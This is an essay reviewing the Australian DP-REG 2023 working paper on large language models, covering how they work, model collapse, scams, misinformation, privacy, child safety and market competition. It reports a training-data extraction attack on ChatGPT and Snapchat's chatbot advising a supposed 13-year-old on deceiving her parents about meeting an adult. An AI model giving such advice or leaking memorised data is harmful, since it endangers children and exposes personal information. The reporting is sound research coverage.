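# The Digital Platform Regulators Forum's 2023 working paper on large language models

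## The four regulators, their paper and its explanation of language models

The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) is a group through which four Australian regulators share information and work together on digital platforms such as search engines, social media and online marketplaces. In October 2023 the four finished a working paper called *Examination of technology: Large Language Models*. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. In the paper, the regulators explain how LLMs work, what harm they might do in each regulator's field, and why they are hard to regulate.

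The forum dates from March 2022. DP-REG states in its terms of reference that it is not a decision-making body and has no bearing on its members' powers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces competition and consumer law. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates broadcasting and telecommunications and oversees a voluntary industry code on misinformation. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) administers the Online Safety Act 2021, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) regulates privacy under the Privacy Act 1988. Some of these fields are closely related. For example, DP-REG's website lists scams under the ACCC and spam under the ACMA.

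OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and DP-REG cites a report that it had 100 million active users by January. The Australian Government held a consultation on "safe and responsible AI" from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The four regulators responded in July with a joint submission on how existing law applies to AI, and said in it that a working group was already preparing the LLM paper. The paper is dated 25 October 2023. DP-REG (2023) released it on 23 November to mark the launch of its website, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI and the international Bletchley Declaration had both been issued since the paper was drafted.

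DP-REG thanks seven outside experts: six academics from RMIT University, the University of Sydney and Queensland University of Technology, and Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute. The paper covers consumer protection, competition, media and information, privacy, and online safety. The regulators exclude copyright and discrimination law, though they occasionally mention bias. They neither propose reforms nor apply Australian law to the problems they describe, but they attach the joint submission for readers interested in the law.

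The paper has 117 endnotes. About 45 cite the press, mostly from the first half of 2023, and about 22 cite official documents. About ten cite research papers, several of them preprints, and six cite companies that sell security software, such as Norton and McAfee. Most of the rest cite company announcements, commentary and definitions. This mix is understandable for a technology that had been publicly available for less than a year, but a news story can rarely establish how often something happens, even when it establishes that it happened once.

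### From prompt to reply

DP-REG describes what happens to a prompt (the text a user types in) as a short sequence:

1. The model encodes the prompt as a series of numbers, arranged so that similar prompts get similar values. Some models include the earlier conversation.
2. The numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node takes numbers in, applies weights and returns a result. These weights are the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
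3. A last layer, the output layer, produces a final set of numbers.
4. The system decodes those numbers into text.
5. Some chatbots then check the text for offensive or prohibited content.
6. The chatbot sends the reply.

This is a fair sketch, but an LLM produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A reader who had only these steps would probably think the network produces the whole reply at once.

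Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues used one with about 128,000 entries in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). A model looks up a list of numbers for each token in the prompt. Tokens with related uses, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", tend to have similar lists.

The other missing piece is attention, the mechanism that lets the model use context. At each layer, the model computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" for every token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, gives closer matches larger weights, and adds up the values according to those weights. So when the model predicts the word after "The capital of Australia is", it can draw on "capital" and "Australia" while largely ignoring "The". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues,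 2021) points out that older language models usually predicted each word from five or fewer preceding words. Attention is a large part of why LLMs can stay on topic for paragraphs.

The output layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. In an invented example with a vocabulary of only three tokens, that sum is 69.5.

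| Next token | Score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 54.6 | 79% |
| Sydney | 2.5 | 12.2 | 18% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it will name the wrong city roughly one time in five. Developers can make the draw less random by dividing the scores by a number below 1, known as the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's share rises to about 95%. Always taking the top-scoring token would remove the error here, but only because the right answer happens to have the top score.

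The software adds each drawn token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the draw gave "Sydney", every later token follows a text that already names Sydney, and the most likely continuations are ones that fit. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported but shows no sign of this in its grammar or tone.

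All this assumes a finished model, and DP-REG says little about how developers make one, beyond the point that algorithms learn from vast amounts of data to predict and approximate relationships. The paper uses the term "pre-training" once, in the pages on privacy, without explaining it. In pre-training, developers start with random parameters and give the network a piece of text. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the network becomes very good at continuing text.

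A model that continues text well is not yet a useful chatbot, since it might plausibly continue a question with another question. Developers therefore fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many then use human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the developers adjust the LLM towards replies that the second model scores highly. For a regulator, this may be the most important omission from DP-REG's account, because much of what a chatbot will and won't do comes from these later stages. The only safeguard the account describes is a check on the finished text.

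DP-REG finished drafting its next working paper in August 2024. It covers multimodal foundation models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In its published summary, DP-REG says multimodal models learn from exceptionally large datasets in various formats and can take in one kind of data and put out another. The summary does not cover tokens, attention, the token-by-token loop, fine-tuning or human feedback.

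The 2023 paper also contains two small errors. To illustrate how much training data an LLM needs, DP-REG reports that GPT-4 "uses about 1 trillion parameters", a figure from the news site Semafor. Parameters are part of the model, not data, and their number can vary separately from the amount of training data. Kang and colleagues, for example, trained models with one billion parameters on anything from 1 billion to 200 billion tokens. The main text also dates *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to 2022, although DP-REG's own endnote correctly gives March 2021. Neither error affects the regulators' later arguments.

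### Whether the models understand anything

DP-REG states without qualification that LLMs "don't really understand" the language they take in and produce. It relies on the stochastic parrots paper for this claim, so the claim is about as strong as that paper's argument.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues start from the view that a language pairs forms with meanings. They argue that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contains only forms. They say models scored well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the tests, as other researchers had shown by removing those cues. The output seems meaningful, they say, because people who read a text automatically build a picture of who wrote it and what that person meant, even when nobody meant anything. They therefore call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences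 of words according to how probably they combine, without reference to meaning.

The central question is whether a system can get very good at predicting linguistic forms without building some model of what the text is about. It was reasonable to think so in 2021, when BERT and GPT-3 were the main examples, but it is harder now. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the computation inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found internal activity that represented Texas as a step between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". A system that only stitched phrases together should have no such intermediate step to replace. The evidence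 is limited, though, because the researchers estimated that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Mathematics offers different evidence. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as the company reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The complaint about accidental cues hardly applies here, because the problems were new and the checker accepts only valid steps. Someone who sides with Bender and Gebru could still reply that formal proof is the task best suited to a system that only manipulates forms, since the checker also works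 without any reference to meaning. AlphaProof was also a specialised system, and people first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Still, "haphazardly", the word Bender and Gebru's team used for the stitching, no longer describes what these systems do.

Part of the original claim survives. According to the passage that DP-REG quotes, LLMs lack communicative intent, "any model of the world", and any model of the reader's state of mind. The Dallas experiment bears on the second of these. On the first, Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one should ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. Evidence about a model's internal structure can't answer that question, which may well be the more useful one for a regulator. DP-REG's practical point, that people mistake fluency for reliability, doesn't depend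 on whether LLMs have communicative intent or a model of the world. For example, a model could represent Australian geography quite well and still sample "Sydney".

### Training models on the output of models

The other limit concerns data. DP-REG says that human-written text may run short and that developers may turn to synthetic data, which is generated by AI. It also reports a concern that models trained on synthetic data, "including LLMs", may suffer from "Model Autophagy Disorder", in which precision and recall progressively fall.

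The source is a preprint of July 2023, later a conference paper, by Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They ran no experiments on LLMs. They trained one image generator on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on 60,000 handwritten digits, then trained successive generations partly or wholly on the output of earlier ones. Precision here measures the quality of the images and recall their diversity. What happened depended on how much real data each generation received:

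- **Only synthetic images.** Decline was quick, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the researchers tuned the generators to favour polished output, the digits stayed legible but lost their variety, until the model was producing a single set of ten.
- **Synthetic images plus the same real ones each time.** The decline was slower but still came.
- **Synthetic images plus fresh real ones each time.** With enough fresh data there was no progressive decline. In simulations with simpler models, a modest amount of synthetic data even helped, up to a threshold.

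The first result has a mathematical explanation. If you repeatedly fit a bell curve to some numbers and draw new numbers from it for the next fit, sampling error multiplies the variance (the spread) by a random factor each time. That factor averages 1, but a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 leaves only 0.75 of the original variance, and over many rounds such products shrink towards zero. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes with probability one, even when nobody favours polished output.

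DP-REG's one-sentence version omits two details. The researchers concluded that quality *or* diversity declines, and only "without enough fresh real data in each generation". The condition matters a good deal because developers rarely discard their human text. The researchers argue that the idea carries over to language, and other groups have reported degradation in language models too, so DP-REG's extension to LLMs was reasonable in 2023, though still a guess.

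Later theoretical findings are mixed. The review of earlier work in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reports that training loops that mix in synthetic data need not collapse if its share is low enough. The survey *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) is more pessimistic and treats even fresh real data as a temporary remedy, which is hard to reconcile with the third experiment above. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result called "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress.

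That last figure describes something milder than the illegible digits. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports that a small proportion of synthetic data leaves a floor of error that more data cannot remove. The model stops improving rather than getting worse each generation, and how much the floor matters depends on how high it is. The paper also analyzes how synthetic data can help by reducing one component of the error.

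Kang and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models, training more than 1,000 of them with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. An existing LLM produced the first kind by rephrasing web pages, either in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and the second by writing new "textbook" chapters from a few keywords. They then measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

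At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbooks alone did markedly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks fell behind it. Kang's team found that the textbook mixtures showed the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, but saw no degradation from the rephrased text. One plausible reason is that rephrasing keeps the content a person wrote, while a textbook chapter generated from keywords gets its content only from the model.

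The kind of synthetic text and its share both matter, so a warning about all models "trained on synthetic data" is too broad. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) notes that LLM developers increasingly use mixtures of real and synthetic data. Kang and colleagues' results are encouraging but limited. They found that larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well, and the largest model they trained was small by the standards of 2026. They also tested only one round, in which one generation of models learned from another. DP-REG relayed a concern about many rounds, in which each new model learns from a web that earlier models have partly written.

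## Harms to people and public information, argued from reported cases

DP-REG argues for most of the harms to individuals from reported cases and warnings: a chatbot that accused a man of embezzlement, websites full of machine-written articles, and a security company's forecast of better phishing emails. A reported case can't show how often a harm happens. It also can't show whether AI made things worse, because that depends on what would have happened without AI.

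Reports of AI scams can increase without any increase in harm. If criminals run 100 scams a year in a hypothetical town, and those behind 30 of them start using a chatbot to write their messages, reporters can find 30 "AI scams" where there were none, even if residents lose the same amount of money. Harm could also rise while reports fall, if AI-written messages are so convincing that some victims never realise they have dealt with a scammer.

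The regulators mostly say that LLMs "may" or "could" cause harm, which suits the evidence they had. Later experiments, audits and official statistics support firmer judgments about some of these harms.

### Scams

In a phishing scam, the sender poses as someone trustworthy, such as a bank, to obtain passwords or money. DP-REG expected LLMs to make phishing more common, more sophisticated and cheaper by correcting spelling, imitating a real company's tone and tailoring messages to particular people. Its main sources are press articles and the security companies Norton and McAfee, which may be right but gain from giving such warnings. The claim that LLMs will make forged documents more convincing has even weaker support, because its source is an article from March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT.

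In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human writers. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, assigned them at random to four groups, and recorded who clicked the link in an email. The participants expected marketing emails and did not know the experiment was about phishing.

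| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The difference between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by chance. The tie between AI and human experts is much less precise. Each group had about 25 people, so one person changes a group's result by about four percentage points, and the true difference between AI and the experts could plausibly be more than 20 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each recipient.

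That unevenness is probably close to real life, where tailoring a message takes a person time but is almost free with an LLM. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, although this figure comes from an economic model, not observed crime. So the experiment supports the regulators' point about cost better than their point about quality. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of LLM phishing as mixed, which is another reason not to rely too much on an experiment with 101 people.

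LLMs can also help defend against scams, which the regulators don't mention in their pages on the subject. In the same work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 emails are too few to estimate how much genuine mail such a filter would block.

Later evidence on romance scams is stronger than anything available in 2023, when DP-REG could cite only a McAfee article. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with what they believed were two people, though one was an LLM. Participants trusted the LLM more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. Three widely used content filters caught none of the romance-scam conversations the researchers tested, apparently because friendly and supportive messages look harmless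 individually.

The researchers also interviewed 145 insiders from scam organisations, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. According to the interviews, these organisations already use LLMs widely. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff made first contact with victims or built up their trust, the tasks that seem easiest to automate. That figure doesn't show how much of this work LLMs have already taken over. The compliance result comes from 22 participants, so it depends on a handful of people, none of whom lost money.

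If AI were greatly increasing the damage from scams, one might expect to see it in national losses. For *Targeting scams* (2026), the ACCC's National Anti-Scam Centre combined reports from five Australian sources and removed the duplicates it could find.

| Year | Reported losses (A$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 2.2 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it can have contributed very little to that year's peak in scam losses. Losses then fell by about 30% over three years, while LLMs became far better and cheaper. Losses rose by 7.8% in 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 those reported to Scamwatch, the National Anti-Scam Centre's reporting service, were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*.

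The fall in losses doesn't rule out an effect from AI. The government opened the centre in July 2023, and telephone companies blocked more than 490 million scam calls and 150 million scam texts in 2025. Losses might have fallen further if scammers had not had LLMs. The centre sorts losses by type of scam, not by whether AI wrote the messages, which most victims couldn't know. Phishing is a small part of the total, at A$98 million in 2025 against A$838 million for investment scams. If AI doubled phishing losses, the national total would rise by less than 5%.

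It is unclear even whether scams are becoming more or less common. Reports to Scamwatch fell by a fifth in 2025, and the National Anti-Scam Centre offers several possible reasons, including better blocking and AI making scams harder to recognise, so that fewer people report them. A survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics points to better blocking, since about 597,000 people experienced a scam in 2024–25, some 80,000 fewer than the year before. The survey includes victims who never contacted an authority, but it still misses people who don't know they were scammed.

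In the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, deputy chair Catriona Lowe attributes the "increasing sophistication" of scams partly to AI. The experiments and interviews make that believable, but the loss figures don't show whether she is right.

### Misinformation and misleading answers

DP-REG distinguishes two ways LLMs might mislead the public. People can use them to produce falsehoods deliberately and cheaply, and chatbots can give false answers to people who asked in good faith.

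The regulators cite a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. By May 2023, NewsGuard had identified 49 websites in seven languages where LLMs wrote most or all of the articles. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that the count had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages by March 2026.

The counts behind this apparent sixtyfold increase are not directly comparable, because NewsGuard changed its method in between. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that in 2023 the analysts searched for phrases typical of chatbots, which would mainly have caught publishers who carelessly left in error messages. By 2026 the company was using automatic detection software, with analysts checking the results, and a site could qualify if a "substantial portion" of its content came from AI. The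 growth since then is easier to interpret. NewsGuard (2026) reports 300 to 500 new sites a month and a total that more than doubled in a year. NewsGuard sells this list to advertisers, so, like the security companies, it has something to gain from a large number.

A count of sites also doesn't measure how many people read them. Many of these sites exist to collect advertising money and may have hardly any readers. Others are political. NewsGuard links 358 of them to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. NewsGuard also reports that one AI-written site claimed two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then picked it up. In this case, the site mattered more as a source for others to quote than for its own readership.

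O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, gives a rough idea of how widely AI misinformation spreads. The fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster analysed 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation, which together had tens of millions of views. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already spreading, so the average piece of AI misinformation probably spreads much less than these did. The view counts also don't measure how many people believed what they saw.

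Chatbots now also pass material from deceptive websites to the public. Before the November 2026 US midterms, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that posed as local news outlets in important House races. Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, which suggests that the problem depends a good deal on how a company selects its sources.

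The regulators illustrate false answers with a defamation lawsuit. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, and Walters sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the statement. The judge also found no negligence or actual malice, according to the ABA Journal, and the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong.

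The ruling doesn't change the fact that ChatGPT invented the accusation, which nobody disputed. DP-REG used the case to illustrate how hallucinations spread misinformation, but it is a poor example because the journalist didn't republish the claim, and Walters's own lawsuit gave it far more publicity than ChatGPT did.

A study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC gives a good estimate of how often chatbots answer ordinary news questions badly. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They checked whether each answer was accurate, was properly sourced, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. According to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. EBU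 (2025) reports that 20% had major errors of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

Gemini raised the overall figure of 45%, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The assistants were also improving. The EBU and BBC report that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between an earlier study and this one. Both results are from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The judges work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, but that seems unlikely to explain why one answer in five contained a major error.

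DP-REG also suggested that chatbots might mislead consumers more than search engines do, because a chatbot gives one confident answer instead of a list of sites to compare, and because it removes the usual signs of quality, such as sources. Chatbots have since begun to cite sources, but Gemini's results suggest that consumers can still be misled, since a citation that doesn't support the answer may reassure a reader who never clicks on it.

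NewsGuard's *Reports* include a test in which leading chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The test is evidence of a gap between languages, but because it was built around known falsehoods, it doesn't measure how often someone with an everyday question receives propaganda.

### Privacy

Unlike the claims about scams and misinformation, part of the privacy claim was never in doubt. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* describes how developers train LLMs on text scraped from public websites, and some of that text is about identifiable people who never agreed to this. People disagree about whether this counts as harm. Those who see privacy as control over one's own information will say the copying is itself a harm, while those who judge harm by its consequences will ask what happened to the information afterwards.

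DP-REG takes the first view when it discusses control, and supports it with commentary such as an article calling ChatGPT "a data privacy nightmare". On consequences, it says LLMs collect and store vast amounts of data, which may increase the risk from data breaches. This conflates two kinds of storage. A company keeps its users' conversations in ordinary databases, where it can find and delete individual records. Training data instead affects the model's parameters, and a passage the model has memorised isn't stored in a single place where it could be deleted.

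Days after the working paper came out in November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that memorisation was a practical problem. By making ChatGPT behave abnormally, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data for about $200. Around 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. An ordinary user would not have triggered the abnormal behaviour, and much of the text was already on the public web. But the finding means that taking a page offline does not necessarily remove its contents from a model.

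Stored conversations have also leaked. In March 2023 OpenAI briefly took ChatGPT offline because a bug was showing some users the titles of other people's chats. The regulators don't mention this incident, although it would have supported their warning better than the general guidance they cite. In mid-2025 Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations, some very personal, that users had shared by public link. Those users had ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, but many probably hadn't understood what it meant. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. The case fits the regulators' worry that people confide in a chatbot without knowing what happens to their words.

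The remaining privacy claim concerns false statements about people. ChatGPT had described Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn in Victoria, as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Hood was the whistleblower, and prosecutors never charged him. He was considering a defamation action when DP-REG wrote, but he later dropped the matter, so no Australian court ruled on it. The case shows how damaging a hallucination can be. ChatGPT had the right person and the right scandal and reversed only his role, so a reader who checked whether Hood was connected to the scandal would have found that he was.

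### Abuse, manipulation and children

In its pages on online safety, DP-REG writes that "real-world harms already exist". This is its most confident statement about harm, but it has the weakest supporting evidence.

The regulators say that LLMs could automatically produce hateful or abusive messages, each worded differently, and flood a platform with them. They cite eSafety's own position statement of August 2023. This is plausible because varied wording would defeat a filter that looks for repeated text, but they report no such campaign. They also say that people have already used LLMs to write convincing messages for grooming, catfishing (deceiving someone with a false identity) and sexual extortion. For this they cite three general eSafety pages about those offences. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues now provide much better evidence that organised criminals use LLMs to impersonate a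 friend or lover, though these criminals target adults and are after money.

The paper cites the wrong source for one example. It describes a chatbot "designed as an eating disorder hotline" that encouraged a user to develop unhealthy eating habits, but the endnote cites a Vice article of 31 March 2023 about a man who, according to his widow, died by suicide after talking with a different chatbot. The description fits a real case involving Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline about two months after that article appeared. It is uncertain how much an LLM contributed to Tessa's advice, because its designers had originally given it prewritten replies. The regulators never discuss the death in the Vice article, which would have been a far graver example.

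The evidence about children comes from Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. DP-REG reports that it told teenagers how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about meeting a 31-year-old man. Both examples come from one Washington Post article, whose author was testing the product. Such a test is excellent evidence that a safeguard can fail, because these answers should clearly never reach a child, but it can't show how many real children received similar advice. The regulators cite these examples alongside a figure of 150 million users between April and June 2023, but the article dates from March, before that period.

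eSafety has since published more of its own information. In February 2025 it warned that some children were spending hours a day with AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, and that the conversations often turned to sex or self-harm. That June it said that under-18s had sent it more than twice as many reports of digitally altered intimate images, including deepfakes, in 18 months as in the previous seven years. The second finding is the firmer of the two because it rests on a count, and the increase is too steep for growing awareness of the reporting service to be a comfortable explanation. However, sexual deepfakes come from image generators. They support a concern about generative AI in general more than the paper's claims about language models.

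### Whether talk of extinction distracts from these harms

DP-REG mentions the risk of extinction from AI mainly to set it aside. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, signed a statement that called reducing this risk a global priority. The regulators respond that focusing on "theoretical" existential risk may make people think current systems are more capable than they are, and could distract from more immediate harms. They cite an article in The Atlantic called *AI doomerism is a decoy*.

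Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

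This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes the public worry less about others. It doesn't settle whether institutions face such a trade-off, which is arguably what should concern a regulator. A parliamentary committee has limited sitting days and a regulator has a limited budget, so time or money spent on one risk can come at the expense of another even if every member worries about both. The experiments also didn't test the regulators' other suggestion, that talk of extinction leads people to overrate the systems they already use.

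## Market concentration, argued from economic reasoning

DP-REG's argument about competition relies much less on reported cases than its arguments about scams or children, because ChatGPT was less than a year old in October 2023 and there was little to report. The regulators reason instead that building and running an LLM takes money, data, computing power and skilled people, plus users whose activity helps to improve the service. They conclude that these markets are likely to tend towards concentration in a few firms, and that newcomers could struggle against the existing technology giants. Readers can now check that reasoning against three more years of market history.

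### The cost of building and running a model

Economies of scale are central to the argument. A developer pays for training once, however many queries the model later answers, so a firm with more customers has a lower training cost per query. In a hypothetical example, two firms each spend $100 million training equally good models. If one answers 10 billion queries and the other 1 billion, training costs the first firm 1 cent per query and the second 10 cents.

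| Running cost per query | Average cost at 10 billion queries | Average cost at 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 11 cents |
| 10 cents | 11 cents | 20 cents |

The smaller firm's average cost per query is more than five times its rival's when a query costs one cent to run, but less than twice its rival's when a query costs ten cents. The difference is nine cents in both cases because it comes entirely from training. When running a query costs ten cents, the smaller firm has some hope of closing the gap, since it would match its rival if it cut its own running cost to one cent. When running a query costs only one cent, the smaller firm's average cost would still be higher even if it ran its model for nothing.

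The training cost in the example is realistic for the period. The ACCC's *Interim report 9* (2024), on search engines, cites estimated computing costs of US$78 million to train GPT-4 and US$191 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

DP-REG lists upfront and running costs together, as if both favoured large firms. Its 2024 paper on multimodal models adds a caution about high running costs. As the example shows, the more a developer spends on answering queries, the less it gains from size alone. The industry seems to be moving towards lower upfront costs and higher running costs, a shift described in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation. A June 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human input, use far more tokens per task.

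Developers still have to buy computing, and DP-REG expected start-ups to rent it from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which may also compete with them. According to the OECD, the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the global market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. High running costs could therefore even out competition between model developers but give their suppliers more power over all of them.

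### Data, legal protection and staff

DP-REG says that an LLM's output becomes more accurate as its training data grows in size and quality. This was broadly right, but the endnote for the claim only refers back to a definition of "language model". DP-REG also says that start-ups with less data will make models more prone to hallucination, but the endnote for that claim only defines "hallucination". So the paper gives no evidence for either step in its argument about data.

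DP-REG adds a qualification of its own, that larger models and datasets bring diminishing returns beyond a certain point. This deserves more weight than the single sentence DP-REG gives it. If doubling the data improves a model only slightly, a firm with half as much data as the leader is only slightly behind. But diminishing returns don't help a newcomer that can't get enough data to reach that point, and DP-REG notes that Reddit, X and Bloomberg were closing off open access to their data.

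In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar (2026) argue that access to data is not currently a barrier, because developers can get it from open sources or buy it in thriving data markets. They write for the Mercatus Center, which generally favours light regulation. Even if newcomers can get data this way, they need money to buy it. The ACCC cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp was worth more than US$250 million. It also says that Reddit reportedly began restricting automated copying of its site in mid-2024, which left Google as the only mainstream search engine with current Reddit results.

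As an example of a financial advantage, the regulators cite Microsoft's September 2023 promise to customers of its Copilot AI software. If a customer was sued for copyright infringement over its use of Copilot, Microsoft would pay for the defence and any adverse judgment. DP-REG suggests that this could become a barrier to entry. The promise is in effect free insurance, so a business choosing between two equally good tools would prefer the one that came with it. A start-up that a single large judgment could bankrupt can't credibly offer the same. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar protection for business customers within four months, so the promise didn't keep out newcomers with rich backers, though it may still deter those without them.

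DP-REG also mentions the small pool of skilled workers. This scarcity makes entering the market expensive, but it doesn't always favour incumbents, because their employees can leave. According to the ACCC, OpenAI reportedly offered senior Google researchers pay packages of up to US$10 million a year. In a later snapshot of AI developments in 2025, the ACCC points to "acquihires", deals made mainly to gain another firm's employees. These could favour incumbents more, since a large company can hire a promising rival's staff without buying the rival.

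### Who leads in late 2026

Having the most data, computing power and users in 2023 did not decide which companies now lead in large language models. Google is among the leaders, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which owned a search engine or a social network when it started. Meta is not in the leading group, despite its vast store of posts from Facebook and Instagram. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leaders.

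Broader figures also show a lively market. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. Technical progress could have lowered prices even under a monopoly, so the turnover among the leaders is better evidence of competition. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically held such a position for only a few months. (This doesn't mean that eight firms have equally capable models, since a cheap model can qualify by being the best at its price.)

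That turnover is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop, in which more users lead to a better service and then to still more users. Such a loop should push an early leader further ahead, but rivals caught up with ChatGPT's models despite its enormous early lead in users. The loop has not been decisive so far, but it may matter more in future, and the OECD still lists it as a risk.

The evidence on money and computing power supports DP-REG's argument much better. Microsoft had reportedly invested up to US$13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider, according to the ACCC. Google had agreed to invest up to US$2 billion in Anthropic, which Amazon also backed. Both newcomers therefore became leading developers with money and computing power from the companies that DP-REG expected to dominate. The regulators had described these investments in 2023 as one way LLMs were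 becoming part of the dominant platforms' services.

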